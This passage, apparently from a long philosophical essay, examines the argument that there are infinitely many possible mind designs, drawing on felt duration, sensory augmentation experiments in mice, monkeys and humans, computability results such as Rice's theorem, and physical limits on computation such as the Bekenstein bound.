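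It is less clear how *much* experience a delayed mind has. D_9 spends 1 nanosecond working for every 9 it spends waiting. If it is conscious only while it works, an hour of running contains six minutes of experience. But an experience might last through the wait, as the picture on a liquid-crystal screen stays the same until the next update, in which case the hour contains a full hour of experience. For the mind that waits a second after every step, the billion-step task would contain either one second of experience or about 32 years. The commenter who described processor clocks thinks the length of the delay has no moral importance, for the same reason that time spent unconscious has none.

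Another commenter on the same page thinks one experience cannot run at two speeds. If time comes in smallest units, and a mind is in one state during each unit, then a slower run contains more states and is a different experience. This would support the premise that different delays make different minds. Mogensen replied that the units of time need not match the moments of experience, so a slower clock could spread the same computation over more units.

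### Felt duration and welfare

Philosophers have studied how speed affects experience mainly because of its implications for welfare. They distinguish how long an experience lasts by the clock from its *felt duration*, which is how long it seems to last. Jason Schukraft, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated in 2020 that the chance that species differ in how they experience time, in ways that matter morally, is about 70%. He thought that songbirds and honeybees may have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. If so, a minute of pain might contain more suffering for a honeybee than for a person, other things being equal.

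Part of the evidence is how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady: about 60 times a second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and 15 for the leatherback turtle. But this measures eyesight, and may reveal little about how time feels. Schukraft's *Research Summary* describes the work as "quite speculative". Only a handful of studies had tried to measure differences in felt time directly in humans, and none had tried in other animals.

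The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that felt duration probably has no importance of its own. One of his examples closely resembles the delay family. Probes record everything that happens in a woman's nervous system from birth to death. Computers with different clock speeds then use the recordings to simulate her life, some in under an hour and others over decades. Many people feel that all these lives contain the same amount of welfare, since they feel the same from the inside.

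Mogensen disagrees. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second and then ceases to exist, and compares it with the same mind feeling the same pain for two seconds. We can pair each moment of the shorter pain with the moment twice as far into the longer one, and the mind could not tell the paired moments apart. Yet the longer pain is surely worse, so two experiences can be impossible to tell apart in this sense without being equally bad.

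This is a good reason to distrust the intuition about Simone, but it is less conclusive about delays. The pain Mogensen imagines is present at every instant of the two seconds. If a delayed mind feels nothing while it waits, delays that double the length of a run add no pain.

Some people defend the intuition by pointing out that every run performs the same computation, and that time plays no part in a Turing machine. Mogensen replies that this is a well-known omission in the model, and that we can't conclude anything about minds from it. Defenders of the computational theory of mind make up for it by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes over each operation. A commenter on an online version of Mogensen's paper tried to save the argument without Turing machines by imagining two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed. But in that example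 the signals themselves travel faster, whereas a delay changes only the gaps between steps.

In one theory of felt duration that Mogensen examines, experience also has gaps. It comes in short bursts, and time feels slower when the bursts are closer together. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, removing the gaps would multiply the pain in an hour by 1 + y/x. If a mind in the delay family is conscious only during its working steps, removing the delay from D_k would likewise multiply the experience in an hour by 1 + k/t, which is ten for D_9 when t is 1. But Mogensen notes that the pain would then be worse because it filled more clock time, so felt duration would still not matter in itself.

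On another theory, time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up relative to outside events. People in car accidents often describe something like this. Mogensen finds the theory plausible but sees no reason why quicker thoughts in themselves should make a pain worse. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a reply to an early version of his paper, uses this theory to argue that felt duration matters. It holds that welfare is valuable only because it is valuable *to* someone, and that changing a mind's speed changes how much welfare happens to a given amount of that person.

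Schukraft and Mogensen also disagree about a comparison with intensity. If the same electric shock hurts one animal more than another, how bad the pain feels matters, not the strength of the current. Schukraft suggests that duration should work in the same way. Mogensen answers that the strength of the current corresponds to the time a hand spends on a hot stove, while what matters is how long the burning sensation lasts, which a clock can measure. He puts the chance of morally relevant differences between species at 10–30%, compared with Schukraft's 70%. His estimate is lower because he doubts that differences in how animals experience time matter morally, not because he is more doubtful that they exist.

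Even if one side is right about welfare, that wouldn't help show that D_1 and D_9 are different minds. An hour-long headache is worse than a five-minute one, but the same person could have either.

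## Adding sensors or manipulators

Yampolskiy gives his third construction a single sentence. A "similar proof", he writes, could rely on an ever-increasing number of sensors or manipulators under the control of one mind design. Call the mind with one sensor B_1, the mind with two sensors B_2, and so on. The argument needs three premises:

1. B_1 is a mind.
2. For every whole number n, the same controlling design with n sensors is still a mind.
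3. Two minds with the same controlling design but different numbers of sensors are different minds.

An argument about arms or other manipulators has the same form. Both arguments require the body to change while the design that controls it stays the same, which is harder to achieve than it may seem.

### One program for any number of sensors

Suppose an engineer adds a microphone to a robot that had only a camera. If the robot's program never reads the microphone, the robot behaves as before, and only its body has changed. If the engineer adds instructions for responding to sound, the robot has a new program, so it is no longer the same design with an extra sensor. An extra sensor therefore seems to make a difference to the mind only when someone also changes the design.

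A program can escape this dilemma if it is written to work with any number of sensors. A heating controller might check how many thermometers it has, average their readings, and switch the heating on when the average falls below 19 degrees. Plugging in another thermometer may change when the heating comes on, but it doesn't change the program's instructions. The controller is not a mind, but a mind could handle its sensors in the same way.

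A program might work out what kinds of sensor it has. Colour vision depends on cells in the eye called cones, which come in classes that respond best to different wavelengths of light. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* shows that the correlations between cones' responses to natural scenes contain enough information to tell how many classes there are and which class each cone belongs to. This computational result doesn't establish whether brains do anything similar.

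A general program of this kind makes the second premise believable, but it also means that B_1 and B_2 run the same string of 0s and 1s, as the minds with slowed-down clocks did. The whole family therefore counts as one program. It contains infinitely many minds only if each pairing of program and body counts as a separate mind, as Yampolskiy's definition allows.

The program also needs time to read its sensors. If it reads them one at a time and each reading takes a nanosecond, a million sensors take a thousandth of a second and a billion take a full second. With a billion billion sensors, the program would need about 32 years to take in its surroundings once. Programs at the far end of the sensor family are then as slow as those at the far end of the delay family, and it is just as doubtful that they are minds. Reading all the sensors at once would avoid the delay, but the machine would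 need more processing hardware for every sensor.

### How much one more sensor adds

The value of an extra sensor depends on how its readings relate to those of the other sensors. The most favourable case is a set of on-off sensors that vary independently. Like n bits of memory, n such sensors can show 2^n patterns.

If the machine can only advance or stop, a fixed rule assigns one of these actions to every pattern. There are 2^(2^n) possible rules, some of which ignore the newest sensor.

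| Sensors | Input patterns | Possible rules | Rules that ignore the newest sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 256 |

Adding manipulators also increases the number of rules. With three sensors, going from one on-off manipulator to two raises the number of possible actions from two to four, and the number of rules from 256 to 65,536.

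These figures grow extremely fast, but they count the possible designs for each number of sensors, not the members of the sensor family, which all share one design. A machine with three sensors follows one of the 256 rules, and a machine that followed a different rule would have a different design.

A design that works for any number of sensors needs a short general rule, such as "stop if more than half of them are on", because a table of what to do for every pattern would quickly become too large. Such a table needs one bit per pattern, which is about a gigabyte for 33 sensors. For 300 sensors, it would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

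At the other extreme, every new sensor is a duplicate of the first and always gives the same reading. However many sensors there are, they show only two patterns, all on or all off, so there are only four usable rules. B_900 can learn nothing about the world that B_1 cannot. Duplicate arms are more useful, since two arms that always move together can lift about twice as much as one.

Many real sensors are imperfect copies of each other. Suppose each thermometer in a room has a typical error of 1 degree, and the errors are independent. Averaging n readings reduces the typical error to 1/√n degrees, because readings that are too high partly cancel readings that are too low. Four thermometers halve the error and 100 reduce it to 0.1 degrees, but a 101st only reduces it to about 0.0995. Halving the error from 100 thermometers would take another 300. If the sun warms the wall they hang on, so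 that they all read 0.2 degrees too high, averaging will not remove that error.

Each member of this family is slightly more accurate than the one before, so no two have exactly the same ability to measure. But the difference between B_100 and B_101 is only about half a thousandth of a degree, and later differences are smaller. Some simple idealised machines provably gain power with every extra reading head, so diminishing returns are not inevitable, but adding sensors does not guarantee such a gain.

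Animals' eyes also show that an extra channel may add little. Most animals use two to four classes of colour receptor, and more than four add little ability to tell colours apart, according to *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*. Mantis shrimps have up to 12. According to *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*, they are unlikely to use all the colour distinctions that 12 receptors would allow, because no known task in nature requires them. Weener, Khachatryan and Baziyan (2026) write in *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* that the animal instead uses the receptors to scan a scene and recognise colours quickly, but less precisely.

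### Animals and people with an extra colour receptor

Biologists have nearly carried out the sensor construction on living animals. Mice normally have two classes of cone, for short and medium wavelengths. Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and their colleagues bred mice with a human gene for a pigment that responds to longer wavelengths, as UCSB's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* (2007) describes. The gene is on the X chromosome. Females have two X chromosomes, and each cell silences most of one. A female with the mouse gene on one and the human gene on the other therefore grows some cones with each pigment, as well as the short-wavelength cones, so she has three classes.

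The researchers showed the mice three lit panels, one of which differed from the other two, and rewarded them with a drop of soya milk for choosing it. Over tens of thousands of trials, the altered mice chose correctly 80% of the time. Normal mice chose correctly a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The altered mice could use a third class of cone even though mouse brains had never evolved to process one.

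Scientific American's *Now You See It* compared the change in the mice's colour vision to moving from a box of 16 crayons to a box of 128, which probably overstates it. The team had selected mice with roughly equal numbers of the two longer-wavelength cones, and *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* calls their new colour discrimination "limited". Phillips (2007), in *New clues to why we see red*, reports that mice do worse than primates would partly because primates have more densely packed cones and many more of the nerve cells that process the cones' signals.

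The mice had the extra pigment from early in life, so their brains might have developed differently. Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, avoided this problem by treating two adult squirrel monkeys that had been colour-blind since birth. The monkeys spent more than a year on a colour test, and always failed to tell certain blue-greens and red-violets from grey. The researchers then injected a virus carrying the human gene into the monkeys' eyes. An estimated 15–36% of the medium-wavelength cones began to make the new pigment as well as their own. About 20 weeks after the injections, the monkeys started to pass the parts of the test they had always failed, and the improvement lasted for more than two years.

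The improvement came at about the time the pigment reached high levels, so Mancuso and colleagues concluded that the brain had not needed rewiring. They suggested that circuits for telling blue from yellow may have handled the new signals. If so, the monkeys' brains resembled a program that can use a sensor its author never planned for. The researchers could tell that the monkeys made new distinctions, but not whether they had new sensations of red and green.

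An extra receptor can also go largely unused. About 12% of women carry a gene for a mild form of colour blindness, which gives them four classes of cone instead of three. In *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010) tested whether such women see a wider range of colours. In one test, the women saw three brief flashes, two of pure orange and one that mixed red and green, and had to pick out the mixture. People with ordinary colour vision cannot tell some of these mixtures from the orange. Of 24 women who carried the more common form of the gene, only one behaved on all the tests as if she had four-way colour vision. She made no errors in the flash test, and repeated the result two months later.

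Weener and colleagues think the brains of most such women probably do not process the fourth class of cone as a separate channel. The differences between the pigments may also matter. The exceptional woman had three clearly separated pigments for medium and long wavelengths. A pigment that closely resembles its neighbour adds little because it is nearly a duplicate sensor.

None of this suggests that an added receptor creates a new mind. The treated monkeys carried on with a test they had learned before treatment, which is good evidence that they kept their old minds.

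### People with an extra thumb

The closest human experiment with a manipulator used the Third Thumb, a 3D-printed robotic thumb worn on the little-finger side of the right hand. Pressing down with the right big toe pulls the thumb across the palm, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers. In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation* (2021), Kieliba, Clode and colleagues compared 20 people who trained with the thumb for five days with 11 who followed a similar programme, most of them wearing a thumb that did not move.

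The trained group had the thumb switched on for about three hours a day and moved it for nearly half of that time. They learned to pick up several objects at once and build a tower of wooden blocks with one hand. Their control improved even when they were blindfolded, and mental arithmetic did not measurably slow their building. They also reported feeling more strongly that the thumb was part of their body.

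But on most of the training tasks, people in the comparison group did better with their five natural fingers than the trained group did with an extra robotic thumb. The exceptions were tasks in which the robotic thumb held an object while the other fingers did something else, such as stirring a cup.

Learning to use the thumb also changed how people moved their other fingers, which bent together less than the comparison group's did. Brain scans taken before and after training, with nobody wearing the thumb, suggested that the patterns of activity for the separate fingers of the right hand had become slightly more alike. This result is less secure because, although the comparison group showed no significant change, the difference between the two groups was not significant either. Scans of 12 trained people about a week later suggested that the effect had at least partly faded. Kieliba and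 colleagues could not say whether the change helped or harmed control of the hand.

People can start using an extra thumb almost immediately. *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device* (Clode, Dowdall and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96. They had up to a minute to get used to the thumb, and 98% then moved objects with it within the next minute. A single short trial doesn't show that people can use the thumb well.

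*Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb* reports that a few minutes' training with an extra robotic thumb changed the signals from the brain's motor cortex to the forearm and hand. The researchers measured these signals while people only imagined grasping objects.

These experiments only loosely fit the manipulator version of the sensor family. Yampolskiy's argument requires the controlling design to stay fixed as the body gains parts, but human brains change as they learn to use a new part. The robotic thumb also adds a moving part without adding a new channel out of the brain. The wearer controls it with toes that already had another job, and cannot use it while walking. *The neural resource allocation problem when enhancing human bodies* reviews the general problem that a brain must find the means to control an extra limb, and may take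 them from the natural body. However, Kieliba and colleagues cite a report that people born with a working sixth finger had normal control of all six.

### When a new receptor is a new sense

The altered mice had a new receptor, but that does not settle whether they had a new *sense*. In "Some Remarks about the Senses" (1962), the philosopher H. P. Grice discussed four ways of telling senses apart: by the properties a sense detects, such as colour or smell; by what using it feels like; by the physical stimulus, such as light or sound; or by the organ and its connections to the brain.

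These criteria can give conflicting results. Grice imagined Martians with two pairs of eyes that detect the same properties, namely colour, shape and size. If the Martians said that using one pair felt completely unlike using the other, he thought there would be good reason to say they had two senses.

In "Making Sense of the Senses" (2002), Brian Keeley leaves experience out of his criteria for a sense because it is of little help in studying other animals. He requires an organ that is suitably connected to the nervous system and that evolved or developed to help the animal respond to a particular kind of physical energy. By these criteria, some fish have an electric sense because they have an organ dedicated to detecting electricity. People lack an electric sense because they have no such organ, even though they can feel an electric shock.

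By these standards, the mice and monkeys did not gain a new sense. They still detected light with their eyes, and just distinguished colours more finely than before. Only Grice's criterion of experience leaves room for doubt, since nobody knows what the new colours were like for them.

Pit vipers detect infrared light with an organ separate from their eyes, whose cells respond to warmth, so there is a good case for counting this as an extra sense. Weener and colleagues describe contact lenses that let people perceive near-infrared patterns by converting the light into visible wavelengths. The wearers can detect something new, but they do so through ordinary sight, because the light that reaches their retinas is visible.

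In "Taxonomising the Senses" (2011), Fiona Macpherson proposed placing possible senses in a space with many dimensions, according to how they score on criteria like Grice's. She argued that the senses need not form a short list with sharp boundaries. On this view, the mice's vision would have moved a short distance within the region that people call sight.

An infinite family in which each mind had one more sense than the last would be more striking than one in which each had one more sensor, but the construction does not provide it, because B_900 might have 900 thermometers and only one sense of temperature. On Keeley's account, each new sense would need its own kind of organ and stimulus, and the construction gives no reason to think there are infinitely many suitable kinds. Macpherson's space could contain infinitely many possible senses if some of its dimensions are continuous, but neighbouring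 senses might differ as little as B_100 and B_101 do.

### Whether the number of body parts belongs to the mind

The third premise assumes that a mind's identity depends partly on how many sensors or arms it has. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's classification of minds, which Yampolskiy reproduces, gives a reason to doubt this. A *singly embodied* mind controls one physical or simulated system, a *multiply embodied* mind controls several disconnected ones, and a *flexibly embodied* mind controls a changing number. The classification depends on the number of whole bodies, so a robot with a million cameras is still singly embodied.

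A program that runs a fleet of drones would be flexibly embodied if drones could join and leave. Suppose it has five drones in the morning and six in the afternoon. If the number of bodies determined which mind was present, one mind would have replaced another at midday, and no mind could be flexibly embodied. The same applies to body parts. The people in the thumb experiment repeatedly put on and took off a sixth digit over five days, and nobody would say they had a different mind each time.

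A defender of the premise could reply that B_5 and B_6 are two separate machines, neither of which ever gains or loses a part. But suppose two robots run the same program, one with five arms and the other with six. An engineer moves an arm from the second robot to the first, so the first now has six arms and the second has five. If the number of arms determined which mind each robot had, the two minds would have changed places, although neither robot's memories had moved. It is more natural to say that each mind stayed where it was and its body changed.

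The defender can still say that five-armed and six-armed minds are different kinds of embodied mind, as a bicycle and a tricycle are different kinds of vehicle. The family is then infinite, but only because the defender classifies minds by their number of arms.

The premise is more plausible for what Goertzel calls *body-centred* minds, which consist of patterns that emerge between a physical system and its surroundings. An extra arm could change those patterns, and so change the mind. But such a mind has no separate controller that could stay the same while the body grew, so it could not belong to a family of minds that share one controlling design.

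Yampolskiy's test for copied minds also counts against the premise. He warns the examiner not to give too much weight to questions about what a mind runs on. A human might be hungry when their robot copy is not, but that difference alone should not show that the copying failed. If hunger does not count, it is hard to see why the number of arms should. B_5 and B_6 could then pass as the same mind if they gave the same answers about everything except their bodies.

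## How large the set of mind designs is

The number, delay and sensor families are only part of the set of mind designs, which also contains minds that differ far more from one another. If every mind is a finite program, the whole set is still countable. The proof has three steps:

1. Every program is a finite string of 0s and 1s.
2. All finite strings fit on one list. Put the shortest first, and put strings of equal length in numerical order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Only finitely many strings come before any given one, so every string has a definite place. The string 101, for example, comes twelfth.
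3. Cross out the strings that are not mind designs and renumber the rest. A string can only move up the list, so every mind design has a definite place too.

Sorting by length is essential. Alphabetical order would begin with 0, 00, 000 and so on, and the list would never reach 1.

Mixing the three families does not produce a larger infinity. Label a mind (7, 3, 5) if its favourite number is 7, it waits 3 nanoseconds after each step and it has 5 sensors. Only finitely many labels have the same sum, so one can list every label by starting with those that sum to 3, then those that sum to 4, and so on.

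The proof shows that a list of all minds exists, but writing it out requires a way to tell which strings to cross out.

### A procedure for finding every mind

Yampolskiy describes a simple procedure that would generate all minds. It checks integers one at a time (his example is 42) and keeps those that encode a mind. If the search starts from the smallest integer, it will reach each mind after a finite number of checks.

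He points out that the difficulty is the check. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever prints a 7. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single test can give the right answer for every program.

The theorem follows from Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a programmer had a perfect test for minds and wanted to know whether some program X ever stops. She could write a new program that first runs X, ignores its output, and then behaves exactly like a known mind. The new program would act intelligently if X stops, and never do so otherwise. She could therefore use the test for minds to find out whether X stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

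Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from settling particular cases, and it does not cover questions about what a program does within a fixed number of steps. For example, one can find out whether a program passes an exam within a billion steps by running it for that many steps.

Yampolskiy proposes to get round the theorem by putting an arbitrary time limit on the check. The procedure then always gives an answer, but the set of programs that pass in time is not the set of minds. Suppose the exam takes a million working steps and the limit is a billion steps. If D_k takes k idle steps after each working step, D_999 finishes exactly on the limit. D_1000 and all the slower members fail, although they would have given the same answers. The check can also pass programs that are not minds, since a program might do well for a billion steps and then never produce any more output.

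Very long programs cause another problem, because a check that runs for a billion steps can read at most a billion bits of a program. If it accepts a longer program, it must also accept every other program that begins with the same billion bits, even if the rest is gibberish. A step limit that grew with the program's length would avoid this but would still exclude slow minds.

A better method keeps raising the limit. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, adding a program to the list whenever it passes the exam. Every mind eventually joins the list, however slow it is. But the method can never rule a program out, because the program might still pass later. It also requires a finite exam that all minds, and only minds, pass. Legg's definition of intelligence refers to a wide range of environments,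 and if that range has no limit, no finite exam can cover it.

### The smallest mind and the largest

Every non-empty set of whole numbers has a smallest member, so Yampolskiy concludes that there is a smallest mind. This is correct, but which mind is smallest depends on the universal machine that runs the strings, because a string that encodes a mind on one machine may not encode one on another. Finding the smallest mind would also require showing that no smaller number encodes a mind, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for that.

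His examples of very small minds are universal Turing machines, provided we accept them as a type of mind. Besides the one with 22 instructions, he lists machines with nine states and three symbols, five states and five symbols, and two states and eighteen symbols. But a universal machine without a program pursues no goals, so it does not meet his definition of a mind. These figures also measure the size of the machine, while in his list of minds he ranks the strings that run on it.

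A mind's number is a poor guide to its complexity, since a very large number can have a short description. Yampolskiy therefore suggests ranking minds by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, though no general method can calculate it. This ranking also has no upper limit because, for any given length, only finitely many strings have a shorter description.

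An infinite set of whole numbers has no largest member, so there is no largest mind. Yampolskiy adds that, given the need for embodiment, the largest mind may be a design at the physical limits of computation. He had met that need by assuming a universal Turing machine, which has unlimited memory. If every mind instead needs a physical body, and physics limits the size of that body, there may well be a largest mind, but then there are only finitely many minds.

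### Minds too large to understand

Yampolskiy also argues that people could never fully understand some minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and among infinitely many minds, some must have far more. He uses the pigeonhole principle to show why this matters. If someone with a million possible states tried to represent a mind with two million, they would have to use the same state for at least two of that mind's states, and so could not tell those two apart.

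Suppose a machine has s states, reads one of a symbols at a time, and writes one of b symbols in response. For each combination of state and input, a designer chooses the next state and the output, so there are (sb)^(sa) possible designs. With two states, two inputs and two outputs, there are 4^4, or 256. The number is finite for every s, so any infinite family of minds that all behave differently must include some with more than s states.

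The weak point of the pigeonhole argument is the meaning of "fully understood". Someone who knows how counting works understands a mechanical counter, even one with more possible readings than a human brain has states. If N is large enough, nobody could memorise M_N's favourite number, but in other respects M_N is as easy to understand as M_1. Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy suggests that one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. A person who could predict M_1 could predict M_N's answers to almost every question. The argument proves that some minds hold more information than a person can, but not that some think in ways no person could follow.

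### Minds with unending decimals

The set of minds is countable only if every mind has a finite description. But if a delay could last any positive number of nanoseconds, including numbers with unending decimals, there would be uncountably many possible delays between 1 and 2 nanoseconds alone.

Cantor's proof shows that no list can contain every possible delay. We can write each delay as an endless string of digits. From any list of these strings, we can build a new string that differs from the first string in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. (Using only the digits 4 and 5 in the new string avoids the complication that 1.4999... equals 1.5.) The new string differs from every string on the list, so the list is incomplete. The same method cannot produce a finite program missing from a list of all such programs, because the string it builds never ends.

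An ordinary program can store some unending decimals, such as the square root of 2, as a short rule that generates the digits. But there are only countably many rules, so nearly all unending decimals have none. A mind whose favourite number was a decimal without a rule would have to store it in a physical quantity, such as a voltage, with perfect accuracy.

Physics probably does not allow uncountably many minds that differ only in a continuous setting, such as the length of a delay. Lloyd writes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that computers using continuous quantities face limits similar to those on digital ones. Even if a delay can take any value in a continuous range, no measurement can distinguish values that are close enough together, and two delays that differ by too little for anything to register have the same effects. There are uncountably many such minds only if settings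 count as different even when they make no difference.

### More thinkers than possible worlds

The philosopher David Kaplan found a paradox that makes the number of possible thinkers even harder to pin down. It concerns possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been, and propositions, which are things that can be true or false. Philosophers often treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. In *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, Chalmers presents the paradox as three claims that cannot all be true:

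1. There are at least as many propositions as sets of worlds.
2. There are at least as many worlds as propositions, because for each proposition there is a world in which it is the only one that anybody thinks.
3. There are more sets of worlds than worlds.

Suppose there were just three worlds. They would form eight sets, counting the empty one, so there would be eight propositions. Each proposition needs its own world, so there would have to be eight worlds. But eight worlds form 256 sets, which would require 256 worlds, and so on without end. The same problem arises with infinitely many worlds, because Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members.

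The second claim is that there is a possible thinker for every proposition, just as the number family has a mind for every whole number. If this were true, there would be more possible thinkers than possible worlds.

David Lewis replied in 1986 that there are propositions nobody could think. As a functionalist, he held that a state is a particular thought because of its functional role, meaning its causes and effects, and he assumed that the number of possible roles has an upper limit. Chalmers objects that Lewis gave no argument for the limit. Ten states allow 1,024 combinations, each of which could define a new role, and infinitely many states allow a larger infinity of combinations. For example, a belief about a number with unending decimals could be defined by its links to beliefs about which fractions are larger or smaller than that number. An infinite being might have all these beliefs,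 and reasoning alone does not seem to rule out infinite beings.

Kaplan himself suggested sorting propositions into levels, so that each is only about propositions on lower levels. Chalmers answers that "All propositions are true" would then not fit on any level.

Chalmers prefers to reject the third claim. Cantor's theorem applies only to sets, and he thinks there are too many worlds to form one. For any infinite number of simple objects, it seems possible that each has or lacks some property independently of the others. The possible arrangements then generally outnumber the objects, so no number, even an infinite one, could count the worlds. If infinite thinkers are possible and equally varied, no number could count them either.

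The paradox does not arise for minds that are finite programs. There are only countably many programs, and each passes through countably many states, so all of them could think only countably many thoughts. But if propositions are sets of worlds and there are infinitely many worlds, there are uncountably many propositions. Most propositions would therefore never occur to any program, which is the kind of gap Lewis accepted.

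### Limits on length and memory

The count is finite if program length is limited. There is one string with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on, so the number with at most L bits is 2^(L+1) − 1. For L = 3 this is 15, and for L = 20 it is 2,097,151. Yudkowsky uses a limit of a trillion bits when he generalises about minds. The formula gives an upper bound on the number of minds, because many strings don't encode one.

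A limit on program length makes the number family finite, since each program has to store its own favourite number. It also makes the delay family finite when the program contains the length of the delay. The sensor family stays infinite under this limit because its members share one program, so making it finite requires a limit on bodies.

The Bekenstein bound is such a limit. *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (Bekenstein, 2005) gives it as S ≤ 2πER/(ħc). S is the system's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, E is its total energy, including the energy of its mass, and R is the radius of a sphere that encloses it. The constants ħ and c are the reduced Planck constant and the speed of light. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts the result into bits.

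For an object with roughly the size and mass of a human brain (1.4 kilograms in a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres), E is the mass times c², and the bound is about 2.5 × 10^42 bits. The object could therefore be in at most 2^(2.5 × 10^42) distinguishable states. That number is finite, although it has about 7.6 × 10^41 digits.

Bekenstein derived the bound by imagining an object dropped into a black hole. If the object held more information than the bound allows, the total entropy of the black hole and its surroundings could fall, which would break an extended version of the second law of thermodynamics. The physicist Don Page suggested getting around the bound by dividing a sphere into more and more thin shells, each of which gives a particle of light more possible states. Bekenstein replied that the walls between the shells have mass, and their energy brings the total back within the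 bound.

The bound applies only to complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak. Physicists have proved Horacio Casini's version of it, which concerns how well one can tell physical states apart. But *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) notes that this version does not perfectly match Bekenstein's original idea of a limit set by size and energy.

The bound would allow a single hydrogen atom to hold about four million bits, but *Genesis*, a paper on the early universe, reports that the bound is probably at least 100 times too high. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, by calculating how many states its energy could take as radiation. All its matter would have turned into energy, so its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Storing one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter would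 give about 10^25 bits.

### Limits on speed and on the whole universe

Energy also limits speed. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, which is about 5.4 × 10^50 for Lloyd's one-kilogram computer. Dividing the work among more parts does not raise the total, because each part has less energy and works more slowly. This limit rules out an infinite family of ever faster minds with the same energy, but it doesn't affect the delay family, whose members get slower.

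Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe so far can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations, on 10^90 bits. If it had spent its entire history searching strings for minds, starting with the shortest and using only one operation for each, it would not yet have finished the strings of 398 bits, about enough to store a 50-character sentence.

Even if each machine is limited, the number of mind designs is finite only if there is also a limit on the largest machine, because otherwise someone could always build a larger one. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, may set that limit. If it stays constant, distant galaxies will recede too fast for anyone here to reach them. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* gives the resulting maximum as roughly 10^122 bits for any one experiment, even if space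 is infinite.

*Universal Limits on Computation*, by Krauss and Starkman, calculates how much information one observer could process in a universe with constant dark energy. Machines sent out at nearly the speed of light could convert matter into radiation and send it back, delivering at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The dark energy also keeps space slightly above absolute zero, which sets the minimum energy needed to process a bit. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives about 1.35 × 10^120 bits. If the machines computed on the spot and sent back only their results, they would process about a sixth as much.

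### Where the three families stop

In a brain-sized machine, each family runs out of something different.

| Family | What runs out | Upper limit on members |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Memory, under the Bekenstein bound | 2^(2.5 × 10^42) |
| Sensor | Matter, if each sensor weighs at least as much as a hydrogen atom | about 8 × 10^26 |
| Delay | Time, if a billion-step task must finish within ten billion years | about 3 × 10^17 |

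Varying a number stored in memory gives by far the most minds before physical limits are reached, because each extra bit of memory doubles the count, while each extra sensor needs its own matter. When minds differ in the delay at each step, a mind that takes a billion steps in ten billion years has ten years for each step, or about 3 × 10^17 nanoseconds.

Larger machines allow larger families, but the families are still finite. With 10^122 bits of memory, the number family could have up to 2^(10^122) members. If all the energy in Krauss and Starkman's calculation were turned into hydrogen atoms and each atom served as a sensor, there would be about 2 × 10^77 sensors and nothing left to build the mind that controls them.

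### Thinking ever more slowly

The delay family would not have to stop if a mind could last for ever. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that life could do so on a finite supply of energy by thinking more and more slowly. Freese and Kinney explain in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that Dyson assumed a creature's speed of thought is proportional to its temperature, while its rate of energy use is proportional to the square of its temperature. A cooler creature would therefore use less energy per thought.

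If a mind runs at 1/n of its original temperature in year n, its total thought, measured in years at the original speed, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit. Its total energy use, measured in multiples of the first year's use, is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never reaches 1.65.

But a cold mind has trouble getting rid of its waste heat. The most heat it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than its energy use falls, so below a certain temperature it overheats. Dyson proposed hibernation, in which the mind stops thinking part of the time but keeps radiating. If in year n it is awake for 1/√n of the year, at 1/√n of its original temperature, its heat production falls as fast as its ability to radiate. Its yearly thought is again 1/n of the first year's, and its total energy use over all years stays below 2.62 times that of the first year.

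This plan gives one mind endless time but not endless designs. Freese and Kinney point out that a finite system can store only a finite number of memories, even if it can compute for ever. By the pigeonhole principle, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and without new input a deterministic program would then repeat the same thoughts endlessly. Dyson hoped to avoid this with an analog memory, such as the angle between two stars, which could in principle hold more digits as the universe expanded. Its capacity would grow only with the logarithm of time, but the storage needed for a favourite number also grows only with the logarithm of that number. Freese and Kinney argue, however, that a finite system must stay finite while the expansion accelerates, because extra material for building memory moves out of reach.

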